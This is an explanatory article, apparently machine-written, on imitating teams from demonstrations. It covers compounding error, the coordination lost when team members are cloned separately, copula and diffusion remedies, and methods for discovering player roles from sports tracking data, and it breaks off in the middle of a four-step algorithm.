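# Learning from the demonstrations of a team: what an imitator can recover of roles, subtasks and shared policies

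## What changes when the demonstrator is a team?

Imitation learning uses demonstrations to train a system to act. Each demonstration is a recording that pairs the situations a demonstrator met with the actions they took. Training turns these pairs into a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers like the method when a behaviour is easier to show than to specify. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs a reward function that scores behaviour numerically, and some behaviour is very hard to score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

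Most of the theory assumes a single demonstrator. Teams such as football defences and operating-room staff are recorded too, but the recordings leave out much of what organises their behaviour. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) includes a small task that shows the difficulty. Alice and a robot called Rob must carry three boxes to a flag as fast as they can. The room is a seven-by-seven grid. At each step, each of them can move one square in any of four directions, try to pick up or put down a box, or do nothing. The boxes are too heavy for one to carry, so a box moves only if both lift it and walk the same way. A recording shows where Alice, Rob and the boxes were at every step, and what action each of them took. It does not show which box Alice was heading for, whether Rob knew, or whether they had agreed on an order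 beforehand.

### Copying one demonstrator

Suppose the boxes are light and Alice works alone. The simplest way to copy her is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict her action from the situation she is in. The learner adjusts the policy π until it gives high probability to the actions she took in the recording, usually by minimising the average of −log π(a | s), where s is the situation and a is the action.

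Cloning is weak because the copy's own actions determine which situations it meets next. One wrong step puts it on a square where Alice never stood. It has no data there, so it is more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further away, a problem called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound: a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as H²ε mistakes over H steps. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, a copy that always stayed in familiar situations would make one mistake on average, while the bound allows 100, one at every step. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the copy acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the copy reached, and the copy is trained again with those answers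 added to the data. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to H if the demonstrator could quickly recover from a slip, but the demonstrator has to stay available for questions.

How badly errors compound depends on the setting, and newer results refine the old quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can need a number of demonstrations that does not grow with the length of the task. Their result requires that total reward stay within a fixed range and that the set of candidate policies be not too rich and contain the demonstrator's actual policy. For robots with continuous motions, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that error can grow as 2 to the power H in the worst case.

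For teams, the main requirement to check is that the candidate policies include the true one. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks in which the learner sees only part of the situation. It found that the cloned policy's error grew strongly with task length, and attributed this less to a shortage of data than to candidates that could not express what the expert was doing. A clone of Alice that takes in positions but does not represent her target has this defect. From the middle of the room, she went up on some runs and down on others, so the clone can only learn to choose between the two at random. More recordings will improve its estimate of how often she goes each way, but not its ability to predict which way she will go on a given run.

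Another family of methods compares whole patterns of behaviour instead of single answers. It works with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The learner tries out its policy, compares its occupancy measure with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the policy until the two measures agree. This works because an occupancy measure partly determines the policy behind it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy measure must agree in every situation they visit but may differ arbitrarily in the rest. The measure must count actions as well as situations. The same paper constructs a cooperative game with two players and three states in which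 a good and a bad joint policy visit all three states equally often, yet the good one earns two thirds of a point per step and the bad one loses one point per step.

### Adding the second pair of hands

Now make the boxes heavy again. The usual formal description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes out in full. With slightly different letters it is the tuple

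⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

I is the set of team members and S is the set of world states. Aᵢ is the set of actions available to member i, and a joint action consists of one action from each member, all taken at the same time. T gives the probability of the next state after a joint action. R is a single reward for the whole team, which makes the problem cooperative. Ωᵢ is the set of observations member i can receive, and O gives the probability of each observation. H is the number of steps, and γ is again the discount factor.

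If every team member sees the whole state, there are no private observations to account for, and the problem is much easier. Seo and Unhelkar posed the box task in this form. Alice and Rob could in principle compute the best joint plan before they start and then follow it, but Seo and Unhelkar remark that real teams seldom coordinate that well, even when everyone can see nearly everything and knows the goal. If the room is dark and Alice and Rob each see only the neighbouring squares, each has to act on a remembered history of private observations, which greatly increases the number of possible policies. With just two actions, two observations and five steps, a single member has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion, and a pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The imitator has to choose among these, often using footage from a ceiling camera that recorded the state of the room but not what Alice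 could see of it.

A joint policy gives the probability of each combination of the members' actions. It is a product policy if each member draws its action independently given what that member observes, so that the probabilities multiply: π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂), where hᵢ is member i's history. Amato defines a solution as a policy of this form, since members who cannot talk while acting have no other way to act. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, also allow a coordinator, such as a navigation app that advises many drivers at once, to draw the whole combination and tell each member its part.

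Suppose Alice and Rob, starting from the same square, both go up in half of the recorded runs and both go down in the other half. If an imitator models each of them separately, each goes up with probability one half, and the two go in different directions half of the time, which the real pair never did. Something outside the recorded state kept them together, perhaps a nod or a rule about odd and even days. Once the model includes that information, the joint policy is again a product of individual policies, because given "top box today" each of them can act independently and still end up in the right place.

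A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which no member could do better by changing only its own policy. Alice and Rob both heading for the top box can be an equilibrium, and so can both standing still forever, since neither can lift anything alone.

Compounding error also gets worse in a team. A copy of Alice that has made no mistake can still land in an unfamiliar situation because the copy of Rob made one. When Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) imitated professional football defences in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, they therefore trained each player's policy on the imperfect predictions of the others. For cloned product policies, Bergerault and colleagues cite a bound of nε/(1 − γ)² on the value any member loses, where n is the number of members, ε now measures how far the worst-copied member's action probabilities differ from the original, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place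 of the task length. DAgger's remedy is rarely available, since nobody can call ten defenders back on to the pitch to ask what they would have done.

### Filling in what the recording lacks

A quantity that influences the recorded behaviour but is absent from the recording is a latent variable. Alice's target box is one. The standard tool for latent variables that change over time is the hidden Markov model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define by two assumptions: the hidden state at each step depends only on the hidden state one step earlier, and each observation depends only on the current hidden state. (Models of teams usually let the visible situation matter as well.)

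An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Alice is equally likely to start out aiming for the top or the bottom box. She steps towards her target 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, and at each step there is a 10% chance that she changes target. After one step up, the probability that she wants the top box is 80%. After a second step up, it is 92%. If she then steps down, it falls to 56%, because the step down could be a mistake or a change of target.

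That calculation took the 80% and the 10% as given, but in practice the imitator doesn't know them either and sees only the moves. Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess at these numbers, uses it to compute how probable each target was at each step, re-estimates the numbers as though those probabilities were correct, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It can converge on a fit that is only locally best, so the starting guess matters. It also labels the targets only as "state 1" and "state 2", so a person must then work out whether these correspond to the top and bottom box.

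### What there is to recover

Learning "the team's behaviour" can mean several things. In the box task, the goal of imitation might be any of the following, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

- Roles, meaning lasting patterns of behaviour that different members can take on. Perhaps one of the pair always picks the next box and the other follows. In football the role might be "left defender", which, as Le and colleagues point out, is hard to define in numbers and which a player may leave in the middle of a move.
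- The subtask assignment: which box Alice is after at step 12, and which one Rob is after. Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, split each member's behaviour accordingly, into a rule for choosing the next subtask and a rule for acting on it.
- Shared policies. If Alice and Rob follow the same rule, swapping them changes nothing, and data on one is data on the other.
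- Who responds to whom. Rob may turn towards the bottom box because Alice did, or because both saw that it was nearest. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, keep this apart from individual habits: they learn each agent's own patterns first and then work backwards to a game that would account for the dependencies between agents.
- The objective. The pair may be saving time or saving Rob's battery, and on most runs the two aims may favour the same route. With several members there is the further question of how much of the reward belongs to whom.
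- Behaviour in off-path states, situations that the team never reached. What would Rob do if Alice walked away from a half-carried box? Tang and colleagues show that even unlimited demonstrations leave this open when the team never went there.

The purpose determines which of these matter. Someone who wants to reproduce the whole team, such as to fill a simulation with plausible box-carriers, needs joint behaviour that matches the team's in the situations the team actually visits. A wrong explanation of why Alice turned round does no harm for this purpose, as long as her copy turns round as often as she did and Rob's copy turns with it.

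Replacing one member is harder than replacing the pair. A new Rob has to work with the real Alice, so he must respond to her as the original Rob did, including in unfamiliar situations, which will arise if he differs even slightly from the original. Copies of Alice and Rob can work very well together and still be useless when one of them is paired with a real partner.

A trainer who wants to explain the team, and perhaps improve it, needs the inferred latent variables to be correct. Suppose the two teammates set off towards different boxes, wasted ten steps and then met at the top one. Copying the detour is enough to reproduce their behaviour, but the trainer wants to know which of them changed target and whether the other had noticed. Seo and Unhelkar have this use in mind when they discuss assessing and improving teamwork. Le and colleagues suggest a related use for football, replaying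 a passage of play to see what another defence would have done.

### What the recording contains

How much an imitator can recover of a team's roles, subtasks and shared policies depends on what the dataset contains, and datasets differ a good deal.

| The recording contains | In the box task | What this gives the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | The squares of Alice, Rob and the boxes at each step | Most moves follow from successive positions. A failed attempt to lift a box alone looks the same as doing nothing. |
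| Actions | Each member's choice at each step | The failed lift is now visible, and it is good evidence of what Alice was aiming for. |
| Messages | "Top box first" | Coordination signals sent during the task, but not conventions or agreements that predate it. |
| Member identities | Which track is Alice's in every run | A way to pool her runs and to tell her personal habits from the role she was filling. |
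| Subtask labels | Alice's target at each step | The assignment itself, for the runs that carry labels. |

The football data of Le and colleagues contain relatively little information. They give the positions of the players and ball, ten times a second, from 45 professional matches, and a given track follows different players in different sequences. If a learner takes the tracks in arbitrary order, the same input can hold the position of the player marking the striker in one example and the left defender's position in the next. Le and colleagues had to sort the tracks by inferred role before a standard policy learner could use them.

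Subtask labels are the most informative entry and the hardest to collect. Seo and Unhelkar got theirs by having participants select their destination on the screen during the task, which works in a web experiment with 33 volunteers. This would be hard to arrange in an operating room and is impossible for existing recordings.

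## What is lost when each member is imitated separately?

Alice and Rob now have to carry a sofa out of a room with two doorways side by side. As with the boxes, they always choose the same one, going left in half of the recorded runs and right in the other half, and nothing in the recording predicts which. Clones trained separately each go left just as often as the original did, but half of the time they head for different doorways and jam the sofa against the wall in between. If a job involves ten such independent choices, the real pair always gets through all ten, while the clones do so with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in a thousand attempts.

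More data or a larger network would not help, because each clone already reproduces its member's habits correctly. Training the two clones in one program with one loss would not help either. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that fitting a product policy by maximum likelihood is the same as running a separate cloning task for each member, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

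### One missing bit

Let p(a₁, a₂) be the probability that the real pair takes actions a₁ and a₂ in a given situation. Its marginals p₁ and p₂ are the members' own action frequencies, each taken without regard to the other. The copies use a product policy q₁(a₁)q₂(a₂). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly the copies' distribution fits the pair's:

KL(p ‖ q₁q₂) = Σ p(a₁, a₂) log₂ [ p(a₁, a₂) / (q₁(a₁) q₂(a₂)) ]

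Cloning with the logarithmic loss minimises this quantity, up to a constant. Multiplying and dividing by p₁p₂ inside the logarithm splits it into three terms:

KL(p ‖ q₁q₂) = KL(p ‖ p₁p₂) + KL(p₁ ‖ q₁) + KL(p₂ ‖ q₂)

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best product policy copies each member's own frequencies, setting q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = p₂. The remaining loss is KL(p ‖ p₁p₂), the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals, which for two members is their mutual information. Training cannot reduce it because it does not depend on q. In the doorway case, the pair gives probability 1/2 to each of two combinations, and the copies give each of them 1/4. The ratio is 2 for both combinations, so the loss is log₂ 2, or one bit.

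The loss depends on how unpredictable the choice was. If Alice and Rob go left on nine runs out of ten, it drops to 0.47 bits. Their copies then clash on 18% of runs and get through ten choices without a clash about one time in seven. If the pair always goes left, nothing is lost, even though the recording doesn't show the convention behind the choice. Larger teams lose more. If five movers always choose the same doorway as each other, and use each of two doorways equally often, the loss is four bits and their copies all choose the same doorway one time in sixteen. In general, the probability that the copies choose a combination the real team used is at least 2 to the power of minus the loss in bits.

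"Best" here means best at reproducing the pair's behaviour. Two copies that always go left also form a product policy, and they never jam the sofa. Maximum likelihood rules out that policy because it gives probability zero to half of the recorded runs. Someone who only wants the furniture moved might well prefer it, but it doesn't imitate the team, and either copy would clash with a real partner half of the time. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the copies' behaviour instead of the pair's, makes "always left" one of the two best product policies, though the divergence is still one bit.

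### When the members' inputs are enough

The calculation applies to each situation as the members' inputs describe it, so the loss disappears if the copies can see what coordinated the pair, such as a signal light above the doorways. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*. If a team's behaviour is a mixture of K product policies, a random signal visible to all members lets them reproduce it exactly while each acts on its own inputs. The signal needs only log₂ K bits, rounded up, so one coin toss that both members can see is enough for the two doorways.

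The loss also disappears if Rob walks behind Alice and sees her turn before he has to choose. His input then contains her action, and separate cloning can learn the rule "go where Alice goes". For the same reason, the loss does not recur at every step of a run, but only when members make a new choice at the same moment. After one step to the left, the movers' positions reveal the choice, and copies that observe those positions will continue left.

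Often the information that would explain the movers' choice existed but was not recorded. Alice may have said "left" when no microphone was on. Adding audio to the data would explain the choice, but the copies could use it only if they could also talk to each other (some methods let imitators develop their own messages instead). Or both movers may have reacted to a wet floor that the ceiling camera did not show, in which case the learner would treat their choice as random. Giving the copies better cameras later would not help, because nothing in training linked the puddle to a doorway. A prior agreement, such as the rule about odd and even days, leaves no cue in the room, although the date in a file name might reveal it.

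Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017), in *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this dependence on inputs into a limit. In their set-up a central policy uses the full state x to choose the best action for every member, and local policies try to reproduce those actions, each from its own part xᵢ. If âᵢ is the action that member i's local policy chooses, then

I(â₁; â₂) ≤ I(x₁; x₂),

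where I is mutual information. In words, the copies' actions cannot share more information than their inputs do. Similarly, a copy's action cannot be more informative about the action it should have taken than its input is. If Alice's and Rob's copies see only the same unchanging room, their inputs share no information, and the bit they need is out of reach.

The limit concerns what is possible, and separate cloning may achieve much less. If there were a clock on the wall, the copies could use it as a shared signal, for example by both going left whenever the minute is even. Cloning would never find this solution, because the clock doesn't help predict either mover's choice in the recording.

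If a member's action and local input are jointly normal, the smallest achievable mean squared error is σ²(1 − ρ²), where σ² is the action's variance and ρ is its correlation with the input. With a correlation of 0.8, the copy cannot predict 36% of the variance. As the correlation falls, the best local policy depends less on its input and stays closer to the average action. Dobbe and colleagues also show that if a member can receive k additional inputs, the best choice is the set that, together with what it already observes, carries the most information about the target action. In their example with ten variables, the best single addition correlated strongly with the target and weakly with the input already in use. Similarly, Rob's copy would gain more from seeing Alice's feet than from a sharper picture of the doorways.

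Local policies can nevertheless do well. Dobbe and colleagues simulated an electricity network with 129 nodes, 53 of them controllable, and trained each controllable node to copy its part of a centrally computed solution using only local readings. On new data, the voltages stayed within their limits, and performance fell short of the central optimum by 0.15% on average and 1.6% at worst. Unlike in the doorway problem, the nodes had no arbitrary choice to agree on, because the central solution was calculated from the state of the network, and local readings evidently contained most of the information they needed. Dobbe and colleagues also treated each moment as a separate problem, and they warn that applying such policies repeatedly could make a system unstable.

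### Early remedies: classifiers, imagined teammates and copulas

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early method of imitating several agents, kept the product form but changed the training signal. It extended a single-agent technique that trains a policy against a classifier, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. In the team version, each member has its own policy and, in the basic form, its own discriminator. Each round of training runs all the policies together, updates each discriminator on the new data, turns its scores into rewards for that member, and improves the policies by reinforcement learning.

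Discriminator i scores the pair (s, aᵢ), the state and that member's own action. It therefore measures whether the member reaches the right situations and acts in them with the right frequencies, but not which actions occur together. The coin-tossing copies of Alice and Rob would score perfectly when they choose, since each picks "left" and "right" half of the time, as in the recording. The clash is visible only one step later, when Alice is at the left doorway and Rob is at the right. A discriminator that receives the whole state can learn that this never happened in the recording, but one that receives only what Alice observes may not detect it.

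Song and colleagues also describe a centralised variant for cooperative teams, in which all members share one reward. This reward can depend on the combination of actions, so it can penalise a clash directly. But the copies still draw their actions independently, so they can avoid clashes only by settling on one doorway. The discriminator can then distinguish their behaviour from the demonstrations because they never use the other doorway.

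The theory behind the method assumes that the inferred rewards lead to a single equilibrium. The doorway game has three: both go left, both go right, or both toss a fair coin. Tossing coins is an equilibrium because, if Rob tosses one, Alice succeeds half of the time whatever she does. Song and colleagues choose the most random equilibrium, which here is the coin tosses, and these jam the sofa in about half of the runs. Seo and Unhelkar object that real recordings seldom come from one fixed team policy. In their example, workers who serve two conveyor belts can divide the work in several nearly optimal ways, and two of them sometimes turn up at the same belt because each sees only the immediate surroundings.

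The method clearly outperformed behaviour cloning in experiments. One task had a speaker who knew which of three landmarks was the goal but could not move, and a listener who could move but did not know the goal. The centralised version matched the expert after 200 demonstrations, while cloning was still far behind after 400. In another task, two-legged walkers carried a long plank over bumpy ground after ten demonstrations on flat ground with heavier loads. Clones failed in 39.8% of attempts and the centralised version in 26.2%. These results provide little evidence about missing coordination signals. In the landmark task, the expert behaviour came from a formula and the speaker's messages were part of the action record, so there was probably no hidden agreement to recover. The gain more likely came from practice in the environment, which corrects compounding error.

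Around 2019 and 2020 several researchers tried to restore the dependence by giving each member a model of its teammates' actions. The joint policy then has the form

π(a₁, a₂ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s, a₂) × π₂(a₂ | s),

with a matching version from the other member's side. This can represent the doorway pair exactly. The trouble comes when the copies act. Alice's copy does not have Rob's real action, so it draws an imaginary one from its model, say "left", and goes left to match. Rob's copy draws an imaginary Alice who goes right, and goes right. Each coordinates perfectly with a partner who isn't there, and they still clash half of the time. Wang and colleagues make this criticism and add that the approach is wasteful. In a team of n, every member needs a model of the other n − 1, these models largely overlap, and nothing guarantees that they agree with one another.

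Their own method learns the members' habits and the dependence between them separately, with a statistical tool called a copula. A copula is a joint distribution in which each variable, taken alone, is uniform between 0 and 1. Training begins with the marginals: a neural network takes the state and outputs each member's distribution of actions as a mixture of bell curves. Next, each recorded action becomes a rank, uᵢ = Fᵢ(aᵢ | s), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution. A rank of 0.3 means that the action is larger than 30% of what this member does in that state. The ranks no longer contain individual habits, only the way in which those habits line up. The last step fits the copula's density c to the ranks. For continuous actions, a theorem by Sklar guarantees that the parts recombine exactly:

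π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = c(u₁, …, uₙ) × π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

If Alice and Rob steer by angle, and their small variations within a doorway are independent, their ranks are either both below one half or both above it. The joint density c of their ranks is 2 in those two regions and 0 elsewhere. The average of log₂ c over their behaviour is therefore one bit, the same amount that separate cloning lost.

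Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated particles, simulated cars and robot football. In the particle task, a hidden random draw at every step selected which of two sets of springs connected the five particles, so the task resembles the doorway problem. Replacing the assumption of independence with a fitted copula lowered the negative log-likelihood of new data (lower is better) from 8.99 to 1.26 for the particles, from 3.24 to 0.07 for football, and only from −0.57 to −0.92 for the cars. These reductions are an estimate of the correlation loss, although a copula can also compensate for some errors in the marginals. A copula that varied with the state did worse than a fixed one in all three tasks, which they attribute to overfitting.

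Another of their comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks. The copula method predicted individual football actions with an error of 0.221, against 0.311 for the best competitor. But squared error adds up each member's mistakes separately, so its expected value depends only on the marginals, not on whether the members coordinate. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than modelling coordination.

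Learning the copula separately should also make it easier to replace a player, since only the newcomer's marginal has to be learned and the old copula can be kept. Wang and colleagues simulated this by doubling one agent's actions. Combining new marginals with the old copula came close to full retraining for the particles (1.30 against 1.26) and football (0.11 against 0.08), but not for the cars (0.45 against −0.95). This was an easy test, because doubling an agent's actions leaves their ranks unchanged. A real substitute might respond to teammates at different moments, and then the old copula would be wrong.

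When the copies act, their ranks must come from a single shared draw. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every member the same list of random seeds in advance, which works for simulating the whole team but does not help a robot whose partner is the real Alice rather than her copy.

### Watching the partner and choosing again

Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-D*, show how well imitated policies can coordinate without a shared random draw or messages. Each robot has its own diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a planned sequence of actions. Different noise leads to different plans, so the policy can go left on some runs and right on others. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error would average the two and head for the wall. In the main manipulation task, each robot plans 25 steps, carries out the first ten, observes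 its own and its partner's position, and plans again.

Minimising Dong and colleagues' joint loss is the same as cloning each robot separately. The loss is the sum of the robots' individual losses, and each robot has its own parameters, so no parameter appears in more than one term. The loss therefore does not support their claim that the coordination comes partly from joint training. The important difference from the closest baseline is that each robot observes the other.

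In one simulated test, two agents had to swap places around a central obstacle. The demonstrations were split evenly among six ways of doing this. The table shows how many of 100 runs had a collision and how far each agent's paths were from the demonstrated ones (lower is better).

| Method | Hit each other | Hit the obstacle | Path distance, agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with an ordinary network | 18 | 98 | 1.93, 1.72 |
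| Method of Song and colleagues | 97 | 99 | 4.67, 7.99 |
| Diffusion, partner not visible | 52 | 1 | 1.20, 1.74 |
| MIMIC-D, partner visible | 12 | 3 | 1.50, 1.24 |

The ordinary clones averaged left and right and drove into the obstacle, a failure that can also happen with a single agent. Diffusion fixed this, but agents that could not see their partner still collided in about half of the runs. The two diffusion methods score about equally well on the path measure, which compares one agent at a time and so does not show the difference between 52 collisions and 12.

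Independent samplers are no more likely than the coin-tossing movers to agree on the first draw, but they can still end up with the same option because they soon see each other's choices and get to choose again. Suppose, as a rough model, that two copies heading for different doorways each toss a new coin whenever they replan, and that once they agree, their positions keep them in agreement. The probability that they disagree is 1/2 after the first draw and 1/32 after four rounds of replanning. The missing bit then causes a delay instead of a failed move, provided that the copies can see each other and can still turn back.

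The copies need some randomness to resolve a disagreement. If each always switched to its partner's last choice, both would switch at once and disagree again. They can learn little about this from the demonstrations, because pairs that never disagreed didn't show how to settle a disagreement.

Dong and colleagues saw this kind of negotiation when two robot arms carried a basket past an obstacle. The arms sometimes set off in opposite directions, wavered, and then settled on the same side. They succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after eight demonstrations of each route. In a simulated version with a rigid pot and 50 demonstrations per route, the arms lifted the pot in 18 of 20 runs and completed the task in 15, while none of the other methods ever completed it. The simulated arms did worse partly because small oscillations could make them drop the rigid pot, whereas the real basket could flex a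 little. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in highly symmetric settings the robots may still choose incompatible options and collide or stall.

When there is no time to choose again, only a better signal will help. Lee and colleagues distinguish this problem from one that training can fix, which is that members copy the errors of the model they learn from. They first train a central model, the teacher, to generate whole joint actions, and then train each member to reproduce its own part from its own observation and its own random noise. If the teacher sometimes aims between the doorways, the members learn to do the same. When a fraction m of the teacher's samples hit the wall, independent copies that match its marginals succeed with probability (1 − m)²/2, so a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time lowers their success rate from 50% to 32%. Lee and colleagues correct the teacher by dividing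 the space of random noise into regions, one for each joint option in the data, and sizing each region to match how often its option occurred.

A perfect teacher only brings independent copies back to 50% success. In Lee and colleagues' version of the doorway test, where two agents must choose opposite actions, independent copies of a perfect teacher still spread over all four combinations. When both agents received the same random signal, with the teacher unchanged, they concentrated on the two valid combinations. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium if no member can gain by ignoring the signal. The copies need a public channel when they act, and Lee and colleagues note that some deployments do not allow one.

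## Can an observer tell who played which role?

Alice and Rob each kept the same track in every recording, so the track identified whose behaviour the imitator was copying. But in the football tracks described earlier, "player 3" may be a defender in one recording and a striker in the next. Suppose the defender stands 20 metres from his own goal on average and the striker 60 metres. If the two recordings are equally long, the third slot of the learner's input averages 40 metres, which is typical of neither player. The outputs are also affected, because the third policy has to learn to hold the defensive line from one recording and to run at the opposing goal from the other.

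This indexing problem grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten outfield players can be listed in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each order gives the learner a different input for the same arrangement on the pitch. The problem arises whether one policy controls the whole team or each player has a separate policy.

Ordering the players by name works for a team that always fields the same people in the same places. Le and colleagues had sequences from different teams and matches, so they preferred to learn one policy per role, which lets the learner pool the data on every left defender. But the imitator first has to infer the roles from how the players moved.

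### From an expert's labels to learned templates

Lucey, Bialkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Representing and Discovering Adversarial Team Behaviors using Player Roles*, started with hand-labelled roles. They filmed an international field hockey tournament with eight cameras, tracked the players by hand through about 25,000 time steps from four matches, and asked a hockey expert to give each outfield player one of ten roles at every step. Each role went to exactly one player, so labelling the roles amounts to reordering the list of players. Listing players by role made the positions more regular, so fewer features were needed to capture 95% of the signal. For one team, it took 25% of the original number of features, compared with 30% when players were listed by identity. For both teams together, it took 15% rather than 20%.

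They then tried to reproduce the expert's labels automatically, using a template that gives a reference position for each role. The method measures the distance from every player to every reference position and chooses the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared distance. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying all 3.6 million possible assignments.

With the average formation as the template, the method agreed with the expert about 50% of the time, compared with 10% for random assignment. A template that varied with the situation raised agreement to 74% for one team and 70% for the other. A linear regression on the team's current centre and spread selected this template from a codebook of the labelled formations in the training data. Most of the remaining disagreements were among the four midfielders, who often changed places, and the team with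 70% agreement swapped roles more than twice as often as the other. With positions from an automatic player detector instead of hand tracking, agreement fell to about 56%, not counting players the detector missed.

These figures are valuable because they compare inferred roles with an expert's judgement, which most later work does not do. But having an expert label formations is impractical for a whole league, so Bialkowski, Lucey and colleagues moved to learned roles. *Large-Scale Analysis of Soccer Matches Using Spatiotemporal Tracking Data* (2014) applied a representation that updates each player's role in every frame to an entire season of professional football, about 400 million data points. *Discovering team structures in soccer from spatiotemporal data* (2016) introduced an unsupervised way to learn the template itself.

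Hobbs, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) summarise the 2016 procedure in *Improved Structural Discovery and Representation Learning of Multi-Agent Data*. The procedure first subtracts the team's average position from every frame, so that the formation stays still while the team moves up and down the pitch. It initially gives each player one role for the whole match and draws a heat map of where that player stood. Then, in each frame, it matches players to heat maps with the Hungarian algorithm. If the two wingers have changed sides, the matching swaps their roles in those frames. It redraws the maps from the new assignments and repeats the process until the maps stop changing. The objective is to minimise the overlap between the maps.

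A single template cannot fit a team both when it is forced to defend and when it is attacking. *Fine-Grained Retrieval of Sports Plays using Tree-Based Alignment of Trajectories* (2017) therefore arranged templates in a tree, with one for each type of situation, and aligned each example with the template for its situation.

Running the Hungarian algorithm on every frame in every round is slow. Hobbs and colleagues avoided this by at first ignoring the rule that each role has one occupant. They pooled the positions from all the frames, fitted a mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions to them, and applied the Hungarian algorithm only once, at the end. This reduced the computation in each round by a factor of about n³ for n players, or 1,000 for ten. Using only the frames in which an event such as a pass or shot began reduced it by another factor of ten and usually changed the template very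 little. A formation now took seconds to compute, so an analyst could check, for example, how a team lined up in the last ten minutes of matches it was losing.

Hobbs and colleagues tested the faster method on 374 matches. It found nearly the same formations as the slower method, with an average difference in log-likelihood of 0.028 per sample. The faster method had the better likelihood every time, but it was optimising exactly that quantity, which did not include the rule of one player per role. Hobbs and colleagues write that, because the methods are unsupervised, "there is no notion of a 'more accurate' formation".

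### Roles without a formation

Templates define a role by a place in the formation. In *Unsupervised Role Discovery Using Temporal Observations of Agents*, Silva and Chernova (2019) wanted roles that describe what a player is doing, and they allowed several players to have the same role at once. Their football data came from a match with eight players on each side. They left out the players' coordinates and described each player by five numbers: the distances to the two goals and the ball, and the counts of teammates and opponents within ten metres. A neural network compressed each one-second clip of these numbers into a short vector, and a clustering algorithm grouped the vectors into roles.

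To choose the number of roles, Silva and Chernova tried every number from two to ten and scored each result by how compact and well separated the clusters were. They distrusted a best score at two or ten, because they expected a match to contain more than two roles and thought that ten would describe momentary actions. They also measured continuity, the proportion of time steps at which a player's label stayed the same. Continuity alone is a poor guide, since a method that gives everyone the same role would score 100%.

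| Method | Roles found | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the raw clips | 2 | 88.6% |
| Recurrent network, then clustering | 4 | 77.1% |
| Linear network, then clustering | 5 | 69.3% |
| Linear network trained further for clustering | 7 | 56.8% |

The two roles in the first row meant only "in my half" and "in my opponent's half". Silva and Chernova preferred the recurrent network, which reads a clip one step at a time. After watching a replay with the roles marked in colour, they named the network's four clusters attacker, defender, midfielder and defensive midfielder.

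Leaving out the coordinates removed little information about position, because a player's distances from the two goals fix his place on the pitch except for a left-right reflection. The clusters could therefore still sort players by how far forward they were, and the cluster names suggest that they mostly did. At 77% continuity, a player also keeps a label for only a little over four time steps on average, so the labels are closer to activities than to lasting roles.

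The second test used *StarCraft: Brood War*, a strategy game in which each side commands an army of many units. Silva and Chernova learned roles from 100 games and evaluated them on 225 others. They withheld each unit's type and whether it was attacking, since this information would have made the roles trivial to find. A simple classifier predicted the winner better from the percentage of each army in each role alone than from the full data on every unit. This is good evidence that the roles summarise the game usefully, although Silva and Chernova suspect that the full data did poorly because it was too noisy for about 200 training games.

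In another test, adding roles to the other data improved predictions of a unit's distance from its base. That result is less convincing because the method learned the roles from features that included that distance, so the role labels may already have contained information about it.

### Learning roles and policies together

All these methods find roles but don't go on to use them. Le and colleagues combined role discovery with imitation because each depends on the other. Training a policy for the left defender requires knowing which tracks belong to left defenders, and the best way to sort the tracks depends on what the policies can learn from them. Their algorithm starts with provisional roles and policies and repeats four steps.

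1. Assign the tracks in each sequence to roles, using the current model of the roles, and reorder them so that each policy always receives the same role.
2. Train one policy per role on the reordered tracks.
3. Run all the policies together and replace the recorded tracks with the simulated ones.
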